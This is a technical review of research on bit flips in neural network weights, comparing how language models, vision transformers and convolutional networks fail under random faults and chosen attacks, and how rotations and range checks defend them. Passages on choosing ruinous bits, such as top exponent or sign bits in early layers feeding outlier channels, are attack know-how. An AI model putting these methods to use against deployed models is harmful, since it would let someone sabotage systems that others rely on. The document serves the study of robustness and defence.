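Many people run language models on their own computers from .gguf files, which hold a model's weights and the information needed to load them. In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched .gguf files of Qwen and DeepSeek models for single bits that damage the model when flipped. They also flipped one bit in the memory of a real machine and cut the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model from 73.5% to 0%.

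A .gguf file can hold weights in many number formats, so the extension doesn't identify which one a model uses. Yan and colleagues' mathematical model assumes 16 bits per weight. The model in their hardware test used Q4_K_M, a mixture in which most weights take four bits, with small integer scales for groups of 32 weights and a pair of FP16 scales for every 256. Yan and colleagues don't say whether the bit they flipped belonged to a weight or to a scale. A flip in an FP16 scale can alter all 256 weights that share it, so the result shows that such a model can fail after one flip, but not that its 4-bit weights are fragile.

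They also compared parts of the model. Average accuracy was 18% after flips in the feed-forward tensors, 24% in the output layer, 29% in attention and 38% in the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors. The text describes the output layer as the most damaging place to flip a bit, which matches the table's figures for perplexity but not for accuracy. The text also attributes to the output layer a rate of reasoning failures that the table lists for the feed-forward tensors. Flips in the file's header stopped the model from working at all.

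Some trials in this comparison may have used more than one flip, because the description of the experiment mentions units of 500. The random control flips left accuracy at 57%. If the models normally scored about 73%, as the one in the hardware test did, that would be a surprisingly large loss from one random flip in a quantised model.

Yan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust. After 5,000 flips, accuracy was 4.8% in a model with 1.5 billion weights and 58.4% in one with 70 billion. But the larger model has about 47 times as many weights, so the same 5,000 flips damaged a much smaller share of its weights. One would expect spare weights to give this advantage when the number of flips is fixed, and we can infer little from it about the fewest chosen flips that would break either model.

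### Does quantisation protect convolutional networks in the same way?

The number format changes how well a network withstands random bit flips. Abumandour tested the same networks in both formats. In FP32, between 10% and 52% of the sampled weights in five convolutional networks had a bit that, when flipped, removed at least a tenth of the accuracy. In INT8, most of these networks still worked after 50 or 100 random flips, although the smallest began to fail at around 40. Gongye and Fei flipped every bit of the weights and biases in a small 8-bit digit network, one at a time, and found that only 0.33% of the flips did serious harm. The INT8 robot models, which contain transformers, tolerated random flips just as well.

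Quantisation seems to protect convolutional networks against chosen bit flips more than it protects language models. For ResNet-18, it raised the number of flips an attacker needed from one to about a dozen, as long as the attacker could change only the weights. Under the same restriction, one flip was usually enough against the language models that Guo and colleagues attacked, whether or not they were quantised.

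Some of this gap comes from SBFA's wider search and best-of-three reporting. With progressive bit search, most of Guo and colleagues' successful attacks on INT8 language models took one to seven flips, while the medians for Rakin and colleagues' 8-bit ResNets were 10 to 18. The language models still look weaker, but the search could also flip bits in their 16-bit tensors, and one attack took 31 flips. Two of the 8-bit convolutional networks in *DeepHammer* also needed few flips, with two for MobileNet-V2 and three for VGG-11.

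Convolutional networks, like language models, can be badly damaged by a single flip that keeps a weight within its normal range. Abumandour tested a defence for FP32 networks that undoes any flip that pushes a weight outside the range of values in the network. It cut the share of ResNet-50 weights with a bit that could halve the network's accuracy from 13% to 0.11%. In the remaining weights, roughly one in 900, a flip can still halve accuracy while staying within that range. SBFA searches for this kind of flip, but Guo and colleagues did not run it on a convolutional network, so the dozen flips that 8-bit ResNets appear to need may partly reflect an older search method.

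## Why most flips do nothing and a few are ruinous

OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, usually keeps working after about 204,000 random flips in its INT8 weights, but a single well-chosen flip can ruin it. Which flips are ruinous depends on the number format. In floating point, they are mostly flips of a weight's top exponent bit. An INT8 weight has no bit that dangerous, and a flip usually does little unless the network multiplies that weight by an unusually large number.

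### Random flips in floating point

Ma, Amarnath and colleagues (2026), in *Error Resilient Transformers*, put random errors into several transformers running in FP32, including Marian, which translates English into French. They tested errors in calculation results separately from errors in stored weights. Without errors, Marian scored 52.7 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. With errors in calculation results, the score fell below 10 at an error rate of 1 in 100,000 and close to zero at 1 in 10,000.

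Errors in the weights did as much harm at a far lower rate. At an error rate of 1 in 10 million, Marian scored 1.07, and GPT-2's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 62.4% to 0.02%. These are averages over 100 random sets of errors. A wrong weight is worse than a wrong result because the network reuses the weight for every token.

GPT-2's linear layers have about 85 million weights, or 2.7 billion bits. If that rate applies to each bit, a typical trial had about 270 flips, and eight or nine of them hit a top exponent bit. Those few probably did nearly all the damage. Ma and colleagues' models began to fail at roughly a tenth of that rate, where the expected number of such hits is just under one.

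They also tested a repair that recorded the normal range of each layer's outputs and set any value outside it to zero. At the same error rate, this restored 64% of the accuracy GPT-2 had lost and about 99% of the BLEU score Marian had lost. The repair left the wrong weights in place, so most of the harm must have come from the oversized values those weights produced.

Capping the outputs at the edge of the normal range worked much less well, restoring 13% for GPT-2 and about 38% for Marian. In Hong and colleagues' AlexNet, a similar cap removed most of the vulnerability. One possible reason is that a language model's normal range already includes some very large values, so a capped error can still be very large.

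Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*, found GPT-2 far more resilient. They picked a share of the weights at random and flipped one random bit in each. The undamaged model labelled 92.7% of film-review sentences correctly. Its accuracy fell to 81.3% with flips in 0.1% of the weights, 75.6% with 1% and 60.8% with 10%. Guessing gives 50%. With 1,000 flips in the feed-forward layers, accuracy was still 92.2%.

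This last result is hard to believe for FP32 weights. Among 1,000 random flips, about 31 should hit a top exponent bit, and the chance that none do is about 1 in 60 trillion. Something in the simulation probably kept the largest errors from taking full effect.

One of Chen and colleagues' own defences also raises doubts. It forces the top exponent bit of every weight to zero, which does little harm because only 1,445 of GPT-2's 124 million weights are larger than 2. They concluded that flips in this bit do the most damage, so the defence should have recovered most of the loss, but at the 1% error rate it recovered less than 3 of the 17 percentage points lost. Some of the loss may have come from errors in calculation results, which the defence doesn't address. Even so, Ma and colleagues' results fit the arithmetic of floating point much better.

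The choice of test also affects how robust a model looks. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Models* (2025) examines the text that commercial-scale models generate after random flips and concludes that the models are "not truly resilient", although they may appear so on measures such as accuracy. A model that only has to choose between "positive" and "negative" can lose much of its ability before its score drops.

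### Random flips in INT8

For *Rotated Robustness*, the researchers gave every bit in OPT-125M's linear layers a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping and repeated this 500 times. The model has 84.9 million weights in those layers, so each trial had about

$$84.9\ \text{million} \times 8 \times 0.0003 \approx 204{,}000 \text{ flips}$$

GPT-2 has the same number of linear weights, and in FP32 it collapsed after about 270 flips.

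In most trials, perplexity stayed close to its normal value of about 25. It rose above 100, the researchers' threshold for failure, in 26 trials (5.2%). About 25,000 of the flips in each trial hit the top bit of a weight, so even the largest change a single flip can make to an INT8 weight is nearly always harmless.

The failure rate gives a rough estimate of how many bits can ruin the model. Suppose there are $K$ such bits, and a trial fails whenever at least one of them flips. If each bit flips with probability $r$, the share of trials that fail is

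$$f = 1 - (1-r)^K$$

With $f = 0.052$ and $r = 0.0003$, $K$ is about 178, or one bit in every 3.8 million. The estimate assumes that a single bit caused each failure, but the researchers traced only some of the failures to a single bit. It does explain how a model can look robust to random flips, which take millions of tries on average to hit one of the 178 bits, and still fail after one flip by an attacker who knows where such a bit is.

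The researchers ran 1,000 trials on each of four other models at the same error rate. The last column shows the formula applied to their results.

| Model | Flips per trial | Failed trials | Highest perplexity | Estimated ruinous bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 204,000 | 26 of 500 | 6,442 | 178 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 859,000 | 2 of 1,000 | 226 | 7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 of 1,000 | 153 | 3 |
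| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 of 1,000 | 934 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 of 1,000 | 32,500 | 115 |

The last two models, Qwen and Llama, are about the same size and went through the same test, yet Qwen failed 34 times and Llama once. One or two failures are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably, but this difference is far too large to be chance. Spare weights can't explain it, because at a fixed error rate per bit, adding harmless bits doesn't make the harmful ones any less likely to flip.

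The estimate for Llama-2-7B also looks low compared with Wang and colleagues' results. They found 64 bits in an 8-bit version of the model that could each raise perplexity to 100 or more. If the same were true here, about 19 of the 1,000 trials should have failed. The two versions may store their weights differently. In this test, each output of a layer had its own scale factor, which limits how far a flip can move most weights.

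At higher error rates, the ordinary flips add up to serious damage. *SANAI* (2026), a paper on protecting weights with hidden check bits, reports that unprotected INT8 language models collapsed at every error rate tested, up to 8% of bits. Models with fewer than three billion weights reached the test's perplexity limit of one million. Larger models had perplexities between 100 and 100,000, which still made them useless.

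### How one INT8 flip ruins a model

*Rotated Robustness* looked for the cause of a failure by repeatedly narrowing down the flips from a failed trial. If each step halves the set, 18 steps can reduce 204,000 flips to one. The paper then tested the isolated flips one at a time and found that some could cause a collapse alone.

A single flip raised OPT-125M's perplexity from 25 to 2,480, Llama-2-7B's from 5.2 to 21,800, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 6.1 to 428,000. In each model, the flip hit the top bit of a weight in one of the first few blocks.

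All three weights received their input from an outlier channel, which is a coordinate of the layer's input vector with much larger values than the rest. In OPT-125M, the channel reached about 6, while its neighbours stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. Ranked by largest value, it came second of the layer's 768 channels. The corresponding channel came first in both of the larger models, and reached 141 in Qwen2.5-7B.

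The damage begins with a multiplication. If a flip changes a weight by $\Delta w$ and the weight's input is $x$, the output changes by

$$\Delta y = x\,\Delta w$$

Suppose a flip changes a weight by 0.5. The output is then wrong by 0.1 for an ordinary input of 0.2, but by 3 for an input of 6, which may be larger than the output would normally be.

In OPT-125M, the flipped weight was in the first feed-forward matrix, so the error first appears in the output of one neuron. The second feed-forward matrix multiplies that output by 768 weights and adds one product to each coordinate of the running sum. The residual connections then carry the error into every later block, and attention can copy it to other tokens. If the outlier channel is large for most tokens, the same error appears at most tokens even without copying.

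An ordinary flip goes through the same steps, but its initial error is 30 times smaller. Ordinary flips are also sparse. At this error rate, about four in five outputs of a layer with 768 inputs have no top-bit flip among their 768 weights. The errors have different signs and partly cancel.

### Spreading the outliers out

If outlier channels cause the failures, spreading their values over many channels should prevent them. *Rotated Robustness* tests this with a rotation. Let $X$ be a layer's inputs, $W$ its weights and $Q$ an orthogonal matrix, meaning one that rotates vectors without stretching them, so that $QQ^\top = I$. Then

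$$XW = (XQ)(Q^\top W)$$

The model stores $Q^\top W$ instead of $W$ and rotates each input as it arrives. Apart from rounding, the outputs stay the same.

The simplest rotation used in the method mixes two channels:

$$(a,\,b) \;\rightarrow\; \left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}},\ \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

One round of mixing turns an outlier of 6 and a neighboring zero into two values of 4.24. A second round spreads the outlier over four channels at 3 each, and after nine rounds it covers 512 channels at about 0.27 each, which is close to an ordinary value. A flip that changes a weight by 0.5 then causes an error of about 0.13 instead of 3.

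Rotation removes the small number of flips that were far worse than average, but it doesn't make a typical flip less harmful. It preserves the sum of the squared inputs, so the average squared error from a given change to a randomly chosen weight stays the same.

With the same random seeds as before, none of the four rotated models failed in 1,000 trials. This is strong evidence that rotation prevents failures in Qwen2.5-7B, which had failed 34 times without it. Its highest perplexity in any trial fell from 32,500 to 8.4. The evidence is weak for the two Llama models, because a model that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. The researchers did not repeat the random test on a rotated OPT-125M, the model where they first traced the cause.

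QuaRot, a rotation that other researchers designed to make quantisation more accurate, also prevented every failure. So did Nazari and colleagues' rewiring, which splits the inputs of important weights instead. All three defences reduce the largest number that any one stored weight multiplies. The results support the explanation but don't show that rotation is the only effective defence.

A more specific test used two versions of the rotation with the same amount of mixing. One mixed the outlier channels most thoroughly, and the other assigned the mixing to channels at random. After an attack of 100 flips chosen by progressive bit search, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.3 with the first version and 181,000 with the second. The first version also did better in all 11 other comparisons. This is good evidence that the outlier channels themselves matter, since the two versions differed in little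 else.

Without a defence, each of the study's eight models exceeded a perplexity of 100 within 2 to 18 flips chosen by progressive bit search. With the rotation, six models were still below that perplexity after 100 flips, and the other two took 79 and 99 flips to reach it.

The rotated models still depend on the outliers. To reproduce the damage from the original single flip, the researchers had to change 1,906 bits in OPT-125M, 6,133 in Qwen2.5-7B and 12,197 in Llama-2-7B, and each model then collapsed as before. An attacker might find a way to break the rotated models with fewer changes, but repeating the original flip won't work.

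These attacks could change only the INT8 weights of linear layers, but an attacker could also target normalisation weights or scale factors. The rotation does not protect normalisation weights, because each one scales a single channel and mixing the channels would change the result.

### Where the outliers come from

The most extreme outliers in language models are called massive activations. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) summarises what Sun and colleagues found about them in 2024. A model typically has fewer than ten at a time, and they are orders of magnitude larger than other activations. They stay in the same channels, often appear on the first token or on punctuation, and hardly depend on what the text is about. Setting them to zero badly damages the model, but replacing them with their average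 value makes almost no difference, so the model seems to use them as constants.

Fahradyan and colleagues measured how much a language model's accuracy depends on its few largest activations. In a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, setting the four largest activations to zero cut next-token accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%, while setting four random ones to zero left it at 63.7%. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, removing the six largest cut accuracy from 41.2% to 21.1%, while removing six random ones left it at 40.6%.

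A flip can therefore do serious harm in a second way, by changing or removing a massive activation that the model needs. A massive activation gives its token a key that scores highly against almost any query, so other tokens direct most of their attention to it. This "attention sink" takes up their attention when they have nothing useful to copy. One probable effect of losing it is that tokens would mix in information from one another that normally gets little weight.

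Very few weights may be responsible for a massive activation. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the massive activations in Qwen3-4B to one layer. Before that layer, all tokens have activations of similar size. Unusually large weights in the layer's normalisation and feed-forward parts amplify the first token's activations, and the residual connections preserve the result.

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more detailed mechanism. In many recent models, the feed-forward part computes two sets of values from the same input and multiplies them, with one set acting as a gate for the other. When one particular gating value becomes extreme, the product grows roughly with the square of the input, and a few columns of the final feed-forward matrix dominate the output. According to the paper, an earlier explanation holds for only a small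 number of models, so the mechanism may differ between models.

Other researchers had found "super weights", individual weights whose removal makes a model worse by orders of magnitude. In INT8, flipping the top bit of such a weight can nearly remove it by bringing its value close to zero.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) found that this collapse doesn't happen in every language model. That fits the large differences between models in the random-flip tests, and Wang and colleagues' suspicion that Gemma-2 was hard to damage partly because its outliers are different. A difference found between one Llama model and one ResNet may therefore be peculiar to that Llama model.

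Subramanian and colleagues also tried to improve two versions of the OLMo language model, with about one billion and seven billion weights, by training only the super weights. They trained between 100 and 8,192 weights at a time, and accuracy dropped to the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers improved the models.

It might be possible to design a model without outliers, but one attempt failed. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 and 290 million weights a separate, protected channel for their answers, to test whether massive activations arise because the residual stream serves too many purposes. The outlier reappeared in the new channel, and pressure to keep that channel sparse made the outlier larger. Rotation avoids this problem because it changes how the model stores its calculation without changing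 the calculation itself.

Outliers may even be useful. Fahradyan and colleagues found that massive activations appear during training at about the same time as resistance to adversarial inputs. When they removed the four largest activations from the small GPT model, the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack fell from 59% to 2%. They attribute this to large activations keeping a network's inner values far from the points where its behaviour changes.

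A large activation makes a small change to the input matter less, but it magnifies the error from a changed weight. This is another reason not to treat robustness to altered images as evidence of robustness to bit flips.

### Which layers are most sensitive

Ma and colleagues put random errors into one type of weight matrix at a time. In GPT-2, errors in the two feed-forward matrices removed 84% and 89% of the model's accuracy. Errors in attention's output matrix removed 35%, errors in the value matrix removed 30%, and errors in the query and key matrices removed about 2%.

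Most of the gap in accuracy loss between the feed-forward and output matrices comes from size. Each feed-forward matrix has four times as many weights, so it receives four times as many flips at the same error rate. If one batch of flips in the output matrix leaves 65% of the accuracy, four such batches would leave about 0.65⁴, or 18%. That 82% loss would be close to what Ma and colleagues measured in the feed-forward matrices. An attacker with a limited number of flips may therefore gain little by preferring feed-forward weights in general.

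The figure for queries and keys is low because those matrices affect only the attention scores, where softmax limits the damage. An enormous error there can make a token attend to the wrong place, but the values it copies from that place are still of normal size. Matrix size doesn't explain the low figure, since the query and key matrices are as large as the value matrix.

The order of layers by vulnerability was different for errors in calculation results. In GPT-2, errors in the value layer removed 74% of the accuracy, and errors in any other layer removed 17% or less. Attention passes a wrong value on to other tokens immediately, while an error in a feed-forward layer at first affects only one token.

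Chen and colleagues found that the embeddings were the most sensitive to errors and the normalisation weights the least. With errors in 1% of a component's weights, GPT-2's score on MMLU fell from 45.2% to 29.1% when the errors were in the embeddings, 31.3% in attention, 39.2% in the feed-forward layers and 43.1% in normalisation. But the components differ greatly in size, so a 1% error rate means 384 flips in GPT-2's 38,400 normalisation parameters and about 394,000 in its embeddings.

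When they made 1,000 flips in each component and tested the model on film reviews, normalisation was the second most sensitive. The model's accuracy was 88.3% after flips in the embeddings, 89.4% after flips in normalisation, 90.5% for attention and 92.2% for the feed-forward layers. This comparison is more relevant to an attack, though the doubts about their simulation apply to it too.

The two studies do agree that early errors are worse. Chen and colleagues found that errors in activations near the input of GPT-2 did the most damage. Ma and colleagues found that errors in the first six linear layers of DistilBERT, a small text classifier, removed an average of 21% of its accuracy, compared with 5% for errors in the last six. An early error passes through more layers and can affect the point where a massive activation forms.

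### Finding weak layers without gradients

If the weak points are where outliers form, an attacker should be able to find them just by watching the activations. The gray-box attack in *Invisible Hands* is based on this idea. Almalky and colleagues looked for the layer where the spread of the activations changed most. In Llama-2-7B, it was the second layer, apparently the same block in which *Rotated Robustness* verified its ruinous flip.

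In the 4-bit version of Llama-2-7B, the method needed one flip to raise perplexity from 14 to 665 and reduce MMLU accuracy to chance. DeepSeek's 7B model took three flips, and its perplexity rose from 17 to about 237,000. Llama-2-13B took 12 flips. The search computes no gradients, so its success strongly suggests that activations contain a good deal of information about where a model is weak.

Almalky and colleagues show that the weak points belong to the model and not to one task. They also describe the weak points as a property of the architecture, which they say is all an attacker needs to know. Their evidence doesn't quite support this, because they searched public models that had already been trained. Training determines which channels become outliers, so two models with the same architecture but different random starting points could well have their outliers in different places. The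 attack is therefore more realistic against a model built from a public one than against one that a company trained from scratch.

### Do convolutional networks have the same weak points?

Fahradyan and colleagues found massive activations outside transformers too, in ResNet-18 trained on small images and in a simple fully connected network with residual connections. The activations grew gradually from layer to layer in ResNet-18 but emerged in the early layers of the transformers. When they removed the residual connections from their networks, large activations still formed but mostly did not reach later layers.

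The multiplication that makes a flip ruinous should work the same way in a convolutional network. A filter applies the same weights at every position in the grid, so a flip in a weight that multiplies an outlier channel produces a large error wherever that channel is large. Nobody has shown how much a convolutional network depends on its outliers. Fahradyan and colleagues removed the largest activations from a vision transformer, the small GPT model and Pythia, but did not report the same test for ResNet-18.

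Convolutional networks certainly have other kinds of weak point, such as the short sums in ResNet-20's first layer, which don't depend on outliers.

Ruinous flips seem rarer in language models, as a share of all bits. In Gongye and Fei's 8-bit digit classifier, 0.33% of single flips did serious harm, about 13,000 times the estimated share in OPT-125M. But their network was far smaller, and serious harm to a digit classifier may be much milder than a collapse in perplexity. These figures are also of little use for judging the risk from an attacker who can choose which bit to flip.

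A fairer comparison would rank the channels of an 8-bit ResNet by their largest activation, flip the top bits of the weights that multiply the most extreme channels, and repeat the test after a rotation. If outliers mattered as much as they do in OPT-125M, the attack would need far fewer flips than the usual dozen, and the rotation would remove most of that advantage.

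## What happens when both kinds of network face the same test

*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* reports the largest test to include both kinds of network. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv attacked 43 convolutional networks and five vision transformers in the same way, all of which sort ImageNet photographs into the same thousand classes. On average the transformers lost more of their accuracy, but which kind loses more depends on how the attacker searches and which bit of each weight they flip.

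### Choosing sign bits without data

The attack, DNL, assumes someone who can overwrite the weights but can't run the model and has none of its data. That rules out gradients, so DNL goes by the size of each weight. The reasoning comes from the same approximation that LeCun's "Optimal Brain Damage" used to find weights a network could spare. Flipping the sign of a weight $w$ changes it by $-2w$. In a fully trained network the gradient is close to zero, so the rise in the loss $L$ depends mostly on the curvature $H$, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the weight moves:

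$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}H(-2w)^2 = 2Hw^2$$

If the curvature is about the same throughout a layer, changing the largest weight does the most damage. Like the gradient estimate, this strictly holds only for small changes.

DNL chooses weights only from the first ten layers, because an early error passes through every later layer. In ShuffleNetV2, a small network built for phones, the largest weights are in late layers. Flipping the five largest weights in the whole network removed 0.4% of its accuracy, while a single flip chosen from the first ten layers removed 94%.

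In convolutional networks, DNL also flips the sign of at most one weight per filter, because two flips in the same filter can cancel. If the two weights multiply inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the filter's output changes by $-2(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and an edge-detecting filter has positive weights beside negative ones, so the two terms often have opposite signs. In MobileNetV3-Large, two flips removed 81% of the accuracy. A third flip in the same filter as an earlier one reduced the accuracy loss to 47%, while a third flip in a different filter raised it to 94%.

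A second version of the attack runs the network once on random noise and adds a gradient term to each weight's score. The best-known result in the paper, that two flips remove 99.8% of ResNet-50's accuracy, comes from this one-pass version. With the version that never runs the network, two flips removed 6.6% and ten removed 52%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 99.7% for eight flips, against 41% in its full list of results, so the figures for this network are shaky.)

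### Forty-eight image classifiers

Galil and colleagues list the results for every network but do not compare the two kinds. The figures below, calculated from their list, show the average share of accuracy each family lost across attacks of one to ten flips.

| Family | Networks | Pass-free version | One-pass version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 5 | 93% | 89% |
| MobileNet, MnasNet, ShuffleNet | 7 | 95% | 96% |
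| VGG | 4 | 77% | 77% |
| RegNet | 7 | 54% | 55% |
| EfficientNet | 11 | 47% | 46% |
| ResNet | 5 | 39% | 53% |
| ConvNeXt | 4 | 34% | 59% |
| Other convolutional | 5 | 60% | 44% |
| All convolutional | 43 | 58% | 60% |

The gap is widest for a single flip. In the pass-free version, one flip removed an average of 75% of the transformers' accuracy and 20% of the convolutional networks'. Both kinds of network did the same task in the same number format, so this is direct evidence against the belief that transformers are more robust.

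This comparison doesn't show that convolutional networks as a group are robust. The small ones made for phones did as badly as the transformers, and losses across the 43 networks range from 8% to 99.6%. The five transformers also share one design and differ only in size and in how they divide the image, so they count as fewer than five independent pieces of evidence. Two of the EfficientNet rows contain only round numbers and look more like estimates than measurements, but leaving them out changes the pass-free convolutional average by less than one point.

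Bai and colleagues insisted on comparing networks of similar size and accuracy, and the list contains a few that roughly match.

| Network | Weights | Accuracy before | Pass-free loss | One-pass loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 22 million | 81.4% | 75% | 75% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 80.4% | 32% | 99.8% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 29 million | 82.1% | 44% | 80% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 84.5% | 99.5% | 80% |
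| ConvNeXt-Base | 89 million | 83.8% | 16% | 23% |

Among the smaller three, the transformer is the weakest under one version of the attack and the strongest under the other. Only the larger pair's results are consistent, and in that pair the transformer is much more fragile. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that uses layer normalisation and the GELU function, both borrowed from transformers, but those two parts alone evidently don't make a network as fragile as ViT-B/16.

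The first ten layers, where DNL chooses its targets, also make up a much larger share of the transformer. If each weight matrix or set of filters counts as a layer, they hold about 200,000 weights in ResNet-50, less than 1% of the network, and 16.5 million in ViT-B/16, about a fifth. DNL therefore has a better chance of finding something damaging in the transformer.

### The ranking depends on the search

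Galil and colleagues also compared their attack with gradient-based searches, including progressive bit search and ZeBRA (Park and colleagues' version, which uses artificial images). Each table cell shows the number of bits flipped and the resulting loss of accuracy.

| Search | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive bit search | 10 flips, 91% | 5 flips, 99.7% |
| ZeBRA | 10 flips, 46% | 5 flips, 99.7% |
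| DNL, pass-free | 5 flips, 99.3% | 8 flips, 99.7% |
| DNL, one-pass | 4 flips, 99.1% | 1 flip, 99.4% |

The pass-free attack ruined the transformer with five flips, so the extra flips in the two gradient searches came from poor choices of bits, not from any strength in the network. Judged by those searches alone, the transformer would appear at least twice as robust. After five flips of progressive bit search, it had lost 30% of its accuracy, while ResNet-50 was already useless.

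Robustness to chosen flips means the smallest number that works, so the networks should be compared on the strongest attack that any search found. A single flip causes a loss of 97% in ViT-B/16, from the full list, and 99.4% in ResNet-50, which is practically a tie. It is unclear which number format was tested, because the paper gives the same figures while describing the networks as INT8 in one place and full precision in another.

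Which kind of network loses more accuracy can also depend on which bit is flipped. Galil and colleagues repeated the pass-free attack on 11 classifiers, flipping the top exponent bit of each chosen weight instead of the sign. With sign flips, ViT-B/16 lost 99.5% of its accuracy on average and the ten convolutional networks lost 67%. With exponent flips, the transformer lost 47% and the convolutional networks 66%. ResNet-18's loss rose from 39% with sign flips to 99.8% with exponent flips.

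DNL's preference for large weights may explain part of this. In FP32, any weight of 2 or more already has its top exponent bit set, so flipping that bit shrinks the weight almost to zero instead of making it enormous. An attacker targeting exponent bits would choose smaller weights, and ViT-B/16 would probably do much worse than 47%.

Another experiment suggests that a few weights account for about as much of the damage in the transformer as in a ResNet. When Galil and colleagues protected the 0.001% of weights that DNL ranked highest, progressive bit search with up to ten flips reduced accuracy by 41% instead of 82% in ViT-B/16, and by 39% instead of 94% in ResNet-50. MobileNet-V2 hardly benefited. They write that protecting 1% of the weights defeats the attack on every model they tried, but MobileNet-V2 still lost 44% of its accuracy at that level of protection.

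### The same attack on language models

Galil and colleagues then ran both versions of DNL on three language models, using 50 mathematics problems that need a written answer. One of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its feed-forward parts consist of many alternative "experts". Two sign flips in two different experts cut its accuracy from 78% to zero, even though each token passes through only a few experts. The damaged model repeated a stock sentence instead of solving the problems.

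A related test suggests why containment failed. After a single exponent flip, the damaged expert handled only about 4% of the tokens, yet the output was gibberish from the first generated word. The expert had processed part of the question, and attention presumably carried the error forward.

Qwen and ResNet-50 both failed after two flips, but under different versions of the attack. Qwen was more fragile under the pass-free version, in which two flips removed all of its accuracy and 6.6% of ResNet-50's. With the one-pass version, a single flip removed 72% of Qwen's accuracy and 99.4% of ResNet-50's, making ResNet-50 the more fragile network.

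The number of flips needed also depended heavily on which layers the attack could reach. On the four-billion-weight Qwen3-4B, 30 pass-free flips in the first five blocks removed 2.3% of the accuracy, while 14 flips chosen from the whole model removed all of it. On NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 8B, restricting the attack to the first five blocks made it more effective. 32 flips there caused total collapse, while 87 flips chosen from the whole model caused a 93% loss. Wang and colleagues found that this selector did little damage to Llama-2 one bit at a time, which fits the pattern of an attack that works very well on some models and poorly on others.

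Flipping one chosen top exponent bit in the first five blocks still reduced all three models' accuracy to zero. Random sign flips did much less damage. After 100 of them, Nemotron solved 92% of the problems, down from 94%.

### Are larger vision transformers safer?

Zhou and colleagues found that larger vision transformers were less robust to chosen bit flips than smaller ones. Their abstract gives no flip counts or results for convolutional networks, so it doesn't show how the two kinds of network compare.

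The flips concentrate in the attention layers in the earlier workshop abstract, but in the classification layer and the feed-forward layers in the published version. Both versions place them in the first and last few blocks, and the published one adds that protecting the first blocks helped most. Feed-forward matrices hold two thirds of the weights in a standard block, so a search that picked weights at random would choose them most often. The change may come from different models or from letting the search reach more layers, but it is a reason not to treat either location as a fixed property of vision transformers.

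Galil and colleagues' results don't confirm the trend with size. Under the pass-free attack, ViT-Tiny, their smallest transformer, lost 99.7% of its accuracy, the larger ViT-S/16 lost 75%, and the still larger ViT-B/16 lost 99.5%. They also found no clear relation with size in ResNets, RegNets, EfficientNets or ConvNeXts.

The trend reverses for random faults. *Fine-Grained Fault Sensitivity Analysis of Vision Transformers Under Soft Errors* (2025) tested seven vision transformers in INT8, flipping between one in 100 million and one in 100 of their weight bits. Larger models that cut the image into smaller patches generally tolerated higher fault rates, and the fault rate at which accuracy began to fall differed between models by several orders of magnitude. Because the test fixed the rate per bit, larger models also received more flips, so their advantage doesn't come simply from spreading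 the same number of flips over more weights.

The two findings on size are compatible, since a larger model can have a smaller share of harmful bits and still contain one that does more damage than any in a smaller model. But the seven models also differ in image resolution and training recipe, so size may not be the only cause. The study did not include a convolutional network as a control.

### Random faults with a convolutional control

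In Xue and colleagues' comparison of random arithmetic errors, described earlier, the vision transformers did better than the ResNets. Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues (2024), in *Global Clipper*, found the same for object detectors, which draw boxes around objects in an image. They put random bit flips into two transformer detectors, DINO-DETR and Lite-DETR, and two convolutional ones, YOLOv3 and SSD, all using 32-bit numbers. They measured the share of images in which the detections changed or the output became invalid.

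With one bit flipped in its weights, DINO-DETR gave faulty detections for 7.0% of images in one driving data set and 8.6% in another. The flips could hit only the sign and exponent bits, so one in nine hit the top exponent bit, and those flips could account for nearly all the failures. Syed and colleagues compared results layer by layer and concluded that transformers were more resilient than convolutional detectors.

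Their test favours that conclusion, because they injected faults into only the linear layers of the transformer detectors' attention blocks. DINO-DETR also has feed-forward layers and a ResNet-50, a convolutional network that processes the image before the attention blocks. When Galil and colleagues flipped one sign bit in the ResNet-50 of another detector, Mask R-CNN, its score for placing boxes fell from 0.38 to 0.01. Syed and colleagues therefore provide a useful comparison of attention layers with convolutional layers, but not of whole detectors.

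Abumandour and colleagues ran the only test that applies the same procedure and definition of failure to both convolutional networks and language models. They used no search, and they counted a model as failed once it did no better than always giving the most common answer.

Flipping up to 64 bits picked at random from the whole model hardly changed median accuracy in five of the six convolutional networks. The exception, a small speech-recognition network that stores nearly a tenth of its bits in 32-bit integers, failed in 33% of runs. The four language models failed in at most 12.5% of runs. They store less than 0.04% of their bits outside the 8-bit weights, so 64 random flips should hit one of those bits in under 3% of runs. Most of the failures must have started somewhere else, perhaps in the scale factors that small groups of weights share.

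The next test flipped random bits only in the small tensors that stay at high precision. The convolutional networks failed in at least 90% of runs within 32 flips, and the language models in at least 81.5% within 64. In the hardest case of each kind, successful attacks took a median of 14 flips for ResNet-50 and 24 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

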